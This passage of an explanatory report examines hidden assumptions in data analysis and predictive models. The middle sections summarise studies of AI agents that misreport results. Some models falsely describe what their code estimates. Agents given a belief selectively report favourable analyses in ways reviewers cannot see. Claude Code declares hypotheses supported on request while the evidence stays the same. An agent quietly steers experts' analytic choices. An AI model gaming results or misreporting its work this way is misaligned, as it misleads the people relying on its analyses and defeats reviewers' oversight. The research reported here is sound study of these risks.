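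When older models received a description of the setting, about 8% of their responses included misleading explanations, nearly always a false claim that the code estimated the outcome without the intervention. Among newer models that received a description, only two of 1,350 responses did. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether analysts would have done better with the same ten rows and request.

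### Whether familiarity explains the employment results

The employment data came from a well-known American job-training programme. Researchers who study cause and effect have used these data for decades, and they pay close attention to what participants would have earned without training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best here because their training data included this literature. The pair had renamed the columns, slightly altered the numbers and removed identifying details, but the models still named the source of a dataset or related research in some responses.

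The newer models almost never wrote suitable code for the healthcare data, even though the data came from the widely cited study by Obermeyer and colleagues. Discussion of that study has mostly concerned cost as a proxy for need, not the effect of the care programme on cost. The results therefore fit a narrower version of the suspicion, that a model does well when its training data include a solution to the particular problem.

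The code may also have left out the correction where it mattered little, but this probably does not explain the omissions in child welfare. Ignoring past decisions causes more error when a larger share of people received the intervention. Only 0.9% of the patients had joined the care programme, so an expert might reasonably have ignored them. About 10% of the jobseekers had received training, and the child-welfare records were made to resemble those of a county that investigated roughly half of its calls. The correction therefore probably mattered most in child welfare, yet the newer models made it far less often there than in employment.

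The wording may also have helped, since "job training" sounds like a treatment in an experiment, while "screened in" could be taken for paperwork. Researchers could test this by giving models the same numbers once with child-welfare labels and once with job-training labels. Zhang and Coston could not determine how much familiarity contributed. If it contributed a lot, tests on published datasets will overstate how well a model handles a hospital's own records.

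### What a plain description can and cannot do

Adding a short description to the request almost eliminated the problem for the newer models. The description explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, without stating the target. With it, 448 of 450 responses contained suitable code, so an analyst doesn't need formal notation to get the right procedure from these models.

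An analyst who has never considered that the intervention affects the recorded outcomes will not mention it in a request to a language model. In the pneumonia project, doctors explained why asthma patients had a low death rate, and a team that had not spoken to them could not have passed that explanation on to the model.

The remedy also depends on the assumption that the records include everything relevant that influenced the past decisions. When the request was to train only on people who had not received the intervention, almost all the code did so. But only 2% of suitable responses from the older models and 21% from the newer ones named any assumption behind the procedure. Opus 5.5 was an exception in child welfare, where 29 of its 30 responses named one.

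Code judged suitable could still contain a different false assumption. All the healthcare requests concerned cost, so even a perfect response predicted patients' costs, not how much care they needed. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts state the target, the past decision and the records to use for training, then check the code itself instead of relying on the explanation. They have not tested whether this advice improves real projects.

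### One dataset, many conclusions

Decision dependency has a recognised remedy, but many other choices have several defensible options. In one experiment, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of experiment with AI agents, which are language models that can run code and revise their work over many steps. They used the referee data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a survey of American voters. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, yet the conclusions varied widely. On the voter survey, even the analyses that passed an automated audit led to different conclusions about whether people who watch more television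 news have policy views that match their ideology more or less closely.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, but encouraging agents to search for supporting results had a much larger effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. Rejecting these analyses reduced the effect of the instructions but did not remove it.

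Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning a belief to an AI agent could be enough to shift the estimate it reported. They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average gap between the two sides' estimates was 0.020, compared with 0.028 among human research teams with opposing views who had used the same survey. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's answers, the agents' gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear.

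The agents' logs show that the two sides got nearly identical results in the first round. Two agents, for example, found almost the same negative relationship. The agent with the anti-immigration belief reported it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare, while the agent with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them in its next models. The two sides' results diverged as they tried different methods, and the agents then widened the gap by selectively reporting results that suited their beliefs.

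Reviewing the final reports did not expose this selection. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. In a sample of 40 that human experts also reviewed, 31 were each accepted by most of their expert reviewers. These pass rates are rough because the experts often disagreed with one another. The experts had no way to detect the selection because they saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 analyses the agent had left out.

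### Whether agents converge on one method

If researchers all use the same few models, they might all analyse data in the same way. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), using the immigration question that 73 human teams had already studied. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each and compared the results with those of 20 of those teams, chosen at random.

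The agents used more than one method. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, while the human teams produced 342. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones, but none of their statistical models exactly matched one from the sampled teams.

The agents' analyses still showed signs of narrowing. In a typical pair of Codex's statistical models, 70% of the choices made in either model appeared in both, compared with about 45% for pairs from Claude Code or from the human teams. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's did. A conclusion that depends on which countries are included could therefore look more robust across agent runs than across human teams.

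Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, which did not measurably change their estimates. This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues' result, but the two experiments used different models and made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged all of an agent's estimates, which would hide any tendency to report the one that best fit its belief. Together with the modest effect that Bertran and colleagues found, these results suggest that a stated belief can bias an analysis but doesn't always do so.

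An explicit request for support had a clearer effect. When the researchers told Claude Code to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. The estimates changed little. For Codex, the number of such runs rose only from three to five, which could be chance.

Claude Code's verdicts changed mainly because fewer of its plans set a rule for what would count as support. Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in a verdict of support. Under the ordinary instruction, nine plans had no rule, but only two of those runs ended in support. A reader would have needed both the estimates and the verdicts to see that the verdicts had changed while the evidence had not.

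### When an agent advises an expert

Nobody supervised the agents in these experiments. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, under supervision, the agent writes the code while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

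Fifty analysts trained in studying cause and effect worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical decisions they faced on the way:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
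| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | Farms that enrolled | All the cooperative's members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

For each decision, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and they did not tell the analysts. The agent made the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers also instructed it to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

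The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An uninfluenced analyst's choice would match a coin flip half the time, so some of those matches would have occurred without the agent's influence. If no analyst chose an option merely because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of them happened to match, which gives 72 + 14 = 86. Zhang and Coston cite 92% for the outcome measure, the choice closest to picking a target variable.

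The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the clear recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that an agent can influence a recommendation through the choices behind it, without arguing for the recommendation itself.

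KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan for the trial only after 17 participants had started. Early registration guards against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but the gap between 86% and 50% is too large for the late registration to be a serious concern.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, because both options were reasonable and the agent gave honest reasons. A persuasive colleague might have had a similar effect. The analysts' explanations are more worrying. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A written record of such a project would list sensible reasons for each choice, but it would not show that an agent with a different preference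 would probably have led the analysts to the opposite choice, with equally sensible reasons.

In the trial, coin flips decided which option the agent favoured for each analyst. A commercial model may favour the same option for everybody. Suppose 100 teams working without an agent would split evenly between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. If they all used an agent that favoured yield per hectare, and followed it as often as the analysts in the trial did, about 92 would choose yield per hectare. Outsiders would see wide agreement among experts, although most of it would come from the shared agent.

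Expertise may protect people more from errors than from this kind of influence. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals working through a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. Checking can reveal an invalid solution, but there is no error to find in a choice between two valid ones. This may be why neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in Anthropic's trial, as reported in IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

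### Whether AI hides assumptions or makes them easier to find

Working without AI doesn't guarantee a sound analysis. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI in the Anthropic study had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The comparison is weak, because only 11 people worked without AI. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that they chose to do so, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, it is quite possible for an agent to reduce coding and statistical errors while making the remaining assumptions harder to notice.

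Agents can also expose assumptions at a cost few human projects could match. People rarely record every analysis they try and discard, whereas an agent can log all of them. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that passed review, for about $100. The results ranged from strongly negative to positive. The middle 95% spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so on this question the choice of method created more uncertainty than the limited size of the survey. In the logs, results tended to be negative when immigration was measured by the number of immigrants already in a country and positive when it was measured by new arrivals.

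Miao and colleagues use such a collection to calculate what they call an m-value for a published result t:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

If 66 of the agents' 4,392 analyses had results at least as negative as a published result, the published result's m-value would be 2 × 66/4,392 ≈ 0.03. A low value means that few of the agents' analyses had results that extreme in the same direction. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the results reported by the human teams, and for 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and some of those methods may have been better.

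An unusual result is therefore a reason to examine an analysis, not to reject it. In the healthcare requests in Zhang and Coston's study, 147 of 150 responses from the newer models lacked the correction for past decisions when they were given no guidance. If somebody treated those responses as the range of reasonable analyses, the three that included the correction would be the outliers.

Exposing hidden assumptions also requires someone to keep and publish the records. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts along with their code and data, and to report the full range of results. Turner suggests instructing an agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers made similar proposals, such as having agents present the strongest case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. The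 trial varied only which side the agent favoured, so it does not show whether these measures would work.

Even complete logs reveal only the assumptions that differ between analyses. If a hospital asked an agent for 1,000 analyses of its records, it could learn how much the ranking of patients depends on the features or the statistical method. But if all 1,000 used days in hospital as the target, the hospital could not tell from their agreement whether days in hospital measure need.

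## How hidden assumptions can be tested

A hospital can test some of its assumptions with its existing records. Others need new data, and no data can settle the rest. The right test for an assumption depends on where evidence against it could come from, so the table sorts some of our hospital's assumptions by that source.

| Assumption | Possible source of evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The same features point to the same number of days in every group | Existing records, by comparing the model's errors between groups |
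| Admissions did not depend much on how far patients lived from the hospital | Existing records, by comparing patients with the same diagnoses |
| Days in hospital measure need | New data, from nurses' assessments of a sample |
| The ranking works at the second site | New data, from that site |
| Weekly calls help the patients in greatest need | New data, from a randomised trial |
| Patients whom doctors admitted last year would have fared like similar patients if left at home | None, because nobody can observe what would have happened to them |
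| The sickest patients have the strongest claim to a place | None, because this is a value judgement |

Data can refute an assumption more easily than they can confirm it. Suppose a model is built on the assumption that one rule fits everyone. Larger errors for women than for men would refute this, but equal errors would not confirm it, because the model may still perform poorly for older women.

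### Testing for something the model should not predict

Coston designed a test that uses existing records to look for one fault, a model that predicts something it shouldn't. The test works like a placebo. Economists who study a new law often check whether its supposed effect also appears before the law took effect. If it does, something else probably caused it. Similarly, a model of academic success should not predict applicants' race better than it predicts their grades. The test has five steps:

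1. Name one or more outcomes that the model may reasonably predict, such as grades, and one that it must not predict, such as race.
2. Calibrate the model's scores separately for each outcome. Using data set aside for this purpose, fit a curve that turns a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).
3. Calculate each person's loss for each outcome. One option is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and 10% gives 2.30.
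4. Compare the losses. With one intended outcome, check whether the loss for the forbidden outcome tends to be higher. With several, rank the losses for each person and check whether the forbidden outcome tends to come out worse than chance.
5. Conclude that the model passes only if the difference is statistically significant. Otherwise, treat the result as inconclusive.

A model that does not pass may be predicting the wrong thing, or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't. Analysts who test several models or forbidden outcomes need a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance to pass by luck.

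Coston applied the test to a model that uses admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will have above-median grades in their first year. The intended outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was the forbidden outcome. Of the four outcomes, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. The model did not pass when race was the forbidden outcome, and race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race did not pass either, although its scores correlated less with race than with any intended outcome.

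The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. Even a model that produced random numbers would not have passed. Calibration would turn its scores into a 93% chance of being white for every student, for an average loss of 0.25. For an outcome that half of people have, such as above-median grades, random scores give a loss of 0.69. Coston uses separate calibration to remove the effect of such differences, but it does not remove this one. A fairer test would compare how far each loss falls below the loss from always predicting the overall rate. The result is still a reason for concern, because the model's AU-ROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

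Coston also tested COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. Its scores failed both when the forbidden outcome was being under 25 and when it was being Black. They only narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. People under 25 were a minority of the defendants, so the problem with uneven rates may affect the result for age too.

Even if COMPAS had passed, the test would have shown only that it predicts re-arrest better than it predicts age or race, and re-arrest is a doubtful measure of crime. The data also covered only defendants who had been free to reoffend, although courts use such scores for people they go on to detain. Coston recommends that a team whose model does not pass first collect more test data and then reconsider its target. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

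### Rerunning the analysis with different choices

Researchers can also use existing records to test how much a result depends on choices that nobody thought about. In a multiverse analysis, they list the decisions behind a result and the reasonable options for each, then repeat the analysis with every combination. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) did this for models that predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. It varied nine design decisions, such as whether to group ages into bands and whether to leave out race as a feature, for a total of 61,440 combinations.

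The researchers scored each model's fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive or false positive rates. The scores ranged from 0, meaning no gap, to 1, the largest gap possible. They had little relation to accuracy, so a team could often have chosen a fairer model without losing much accuracy. The most influential decision was how to divide the data into training and test sets, which few teams would think of as a decision about fairness. It explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cutoff for a positive prediction explained another 31.3%.

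Simson and colleagues then tested the same models in 28 ways, which differed in which people they included and whether they compared every racial group or only white people with everyone else. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores were at least 0.9 apart. A dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient test, which the researchers call "fairness hacking". Developers can guard against this by choosing the test before they see any scores, or by reporting all the results.

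Tiny groups probably explain some of these extremes. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If a test set contains only one insured person from a group, the model identifies either 0% or 100% of that group's insured people, so a single prediction can raise the score to 1.

The value of a multiverse also depends on which options it includes. Simson and colleagues included dropping small racial groups because people do it, but they strongly discourage the practice. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study in 3,072 ways and concluded that researchers need to justify individual decisions better, because more complex analysis would not solve the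 problem.

Testing only a sample of the combinations can reduce the computing required. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their combinations, about 600, they got almost the same estimates of which decisions mattered most. A small sample could miss a rare but harmful combination, though. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) presents a method for ranking decisions that can also flag those that are harmless on average but cause serious problems in a few combinations.

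### Collecting new evidence

To check a proxy, a team can measure what it actually cares about for a sample of people. Suppose our hospital asks nurses to assess 100 of the 200 patients its model selected and 100 of the other 9,800. They find that 60 of the first 100 are in great need, and five of the second. Adding these up would suggest that 32.5% of patients are in great need, but the selected patients make up half the sample and only 2% of the hospital's patients. The correct estimate is:

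0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.1%

That is 610 patients in great need, of whom 120 are on the programme and 490 are not. The model found about a fifth of them, whereas a perfect ranking would have found a third with the same 200 places. The estimate is rough, because five out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 2% to 11%. The hospital would learn more by assessing more of the patients the model passed over than by assessing more of those it selected.

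Staff at Meta built *proxymate* to carry out such checks. The software first checks whether the sample resembles the whole population. It then tests whether the proxy agrees with the true outcome for individuals, whether it gives the right overall estimate, and whether the relationship holds in other settings. In two of the six uses the paper describes in detail, staff rejected every proxy they had considered. In one of these, the rejection stopped them from using a model trained on biased outcomes. The evidence comes from the company's own staff, but it shows that a check can change what a team does.

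Some teams test a model's practical effect when its target is hard to measure. One participant in Guerdan and colleagues' study had built a model to pick out the clinically relevant parts of medical records, and ran a field study to see whether it saved clinicians time. The time saved was evidence that the model had picked the right parts, though a model that left out something important could also save time.

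External validation tests a model on people from outside its original data, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. It can also reveal unfairness that doesn't show up in the original data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) cites a lending study in which the gaps between groups looked notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. If a new site has recorded its patients' features but not yet their outcomes, a team can give more weight to old cases that resemble those patients. This works only if patients with the same recorded features face the same risk at both sites, which the team can't confirm until it has outcomes from the new site.

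To test the assumption that weekly calls help, the hospital needs a randomised trial. It could draw lots for the 200 places among the 400 patients with the highest predictions. Suppose 40% of patients without calls have an emergency admission within a year, and calls reduce this to 30%. With 200 patients in each group, the trial would have only slightly more than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Repeating it the next year with new patients and combining the results would raise the chance to about 85%. To learn whether the patients at greatest risk benefit most, the hospital would also have to offer calls to some patients lower on the list.

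### Working out a range

No new data can show what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. But an analyst can calculate the range of possible answers. In the earlier example, judges released 600 of 1,000 defendants, 90 of whom missed court or committed a crime, and detained the other 400. The overall risk is 90/1,000, or 9%, if none of the 400 would have missed court or committed a crime, and 490/1,000, or 49%, if all of them would have. These figures are called bounds, and they require no assumption about how the judges made their decisions.

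Adding an assumption narrows the range. If the detained defendants were at least as risky as the released ones but no more than twice as risky, the overall risk is between 15% and 21%. A court willing to release people with a risk of up to 25% could act on this range but not on the wider one. Anyone who disagrees with the court can see which assumption to dispute.

Wide bounds can still support a firm conclusion. Suppose a bank's new algorithm would reject a certain type of applicant. In the past, the bank lent to 90 of 100 such applicants, and 80 repaid. Nobody knows whether the ten who were denied loans would have repaid. Approving all 100 would have been wrong in 10 to 20 cases and rejecting them all in 80 to 90, so approval is the more accurate policy whatever those ten would have done.

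Liu and colleagues, in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, generalize this reasoning and extend it to fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each of two groups, and unfairness by the gap in selection rates. Their method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would make an existing algorithm impossible to improve on. If none would, the method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If they make the stronger assumption that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features, they can estimate the best available trade-offs exactly. The paper is an October 2026 draft and so far contains only theory.

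Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to records that may be wrong. An analyst assumes that at most a certain share of them are wrong, works out the best and worst results this allows, and then increases the share until the conclusion no longer holds. Suppose a health service has 1,000 people in each of two groups. In each group, 100 people have recorded need and the model flags 80 of them, so the groups appear to get equal treatment. Now suppose that up to 5% of the records in each group, or 50, are wrong. If 50 people whom the model did not flag had unrecorded need, the model flagged only 80 of the 150 people who needed care, or 53%. If instead the 20 people with recorded need whom it did not flag did not need care, it flagged everyone who did. The true gap between the groups could therefore be anything from zero to 47 percentage points. The range is this wide because the 50 possible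 errors in each group equal half the number of people with recorded need.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated these calculations and applied them to 14 datasets that fairness researchers commonly use. Every dataset had at least one of three problems: a doubtful proxy, missing people or outcomes, or outcomes influenced by the organisation's other policies. An example of the third is a bank that charges one group higher interest, which makes people in that group more likely to default. One model was trained on a well-known income dataset to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, its true unfairness could have been as high as the measure allows. Equal selection rates was the measure least affected by such problems, because it does not use the recorded outcomes.

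These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall exactly where they do the most damage. Analysts can narrow the range by adding assumptions based on what they know, such as that errors affect both groups equally, but an unrealistic one creates false confidence. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time to see which ones most affect the result. The 5% error rate is also an assumption, although a team could often estimate the real rate by checking a sample of records.

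A team can vary its value judgements to find out how much the results depend on them, as Watson-Daniels and colleagues did with the weight given to different kinds of health need. These judgements have no true answer, so no range can contain one.

### Checklists and legal duties

Teams can test an assumption only after somebody has noticed it. *A Validity Perspective* outlines questions that can help teams notice assumptions. They cover which decision the model will support, whether the target measures what people care about, whether the features have a plausible link to it, whether the model will work for the people it is meant for, and what benefits might justify its weaknesses.

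One question for the team is what it would ask an oracle that could answer anything about the future. In the paper's child-welfare example, it would ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares this with the outcomes it has on record. One such outcome is another call to the hotline, but people may call about a child who is safe or fail to call about one in danger, and they call more often about poor families than about other families at the same level of risk. Another is removal from home, but the agency can observe it only after an investigation.

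The paper criticises yes-or-no checklists because they usually cover whether a team has done everything necessary before release, which assumes there will be a release. Its own questions are about whether a model is appropriate at all. But they are only a sketch with invented answers, and the researchers had not yet tried them with practitioners.

Some governments require this kind of reflection. Since 2019, Canada has required its agencies to assess the impact of their algorithms. In the European Union, the AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to follow set practices for managing data. The European Commission's *Article 10* states that these practices must cover "the formulation of assumptions", especially about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. A developer covered by this rule that uses cost to find sick patients would have to state that it treats cost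 as a measure of need. The article does not explicitly require developers to test that assumption, though it does require them to look for likely biases and gaps in the data.

The duty was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It cited a lack of technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect generally will not have to meet them until their design changes significantly. A hand-written rule such as Robodebt's would probably fall outside the Act.

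### Whether writing assumptions down changes practice

There is little evidence that documentation alone leads teams to build better systems. Mothilal and colleagues note that most toolkits simply prompt practitioners to list their assumptions, which is believed to reduce harm, and that it is unclear how practitioners respond. In their interviews, they found thin records that people seldom read. The Robodebt department went ahead despite a written warning about averaging. The language models that Zhang and Coston tested often described a problem accurately and then wrote code that did not account for it.

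These examples show that documentation can fail, but not how often it helps. Researchers could find out by giving validity questions to a randomly chosen half of a group of teams. They could then compare how often teams in each half changed their target, and how well their models' rankings matched independent assessments of need.

Writing down an assumption gives other people something to check, even if it does not change its author's mind. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes AI agents that rerun a published study with different choices and identify the three to six choices that most threaten its conclusion. They look up what the researchers wrote about each one. If the researchers said that a choice made no difference, the agents repeat that check on the original data and report the numbers. An outsider could do the same with a hospital's statement that days in hospital measure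 need, if the hospital published the statement and gave the outsider access to its records.
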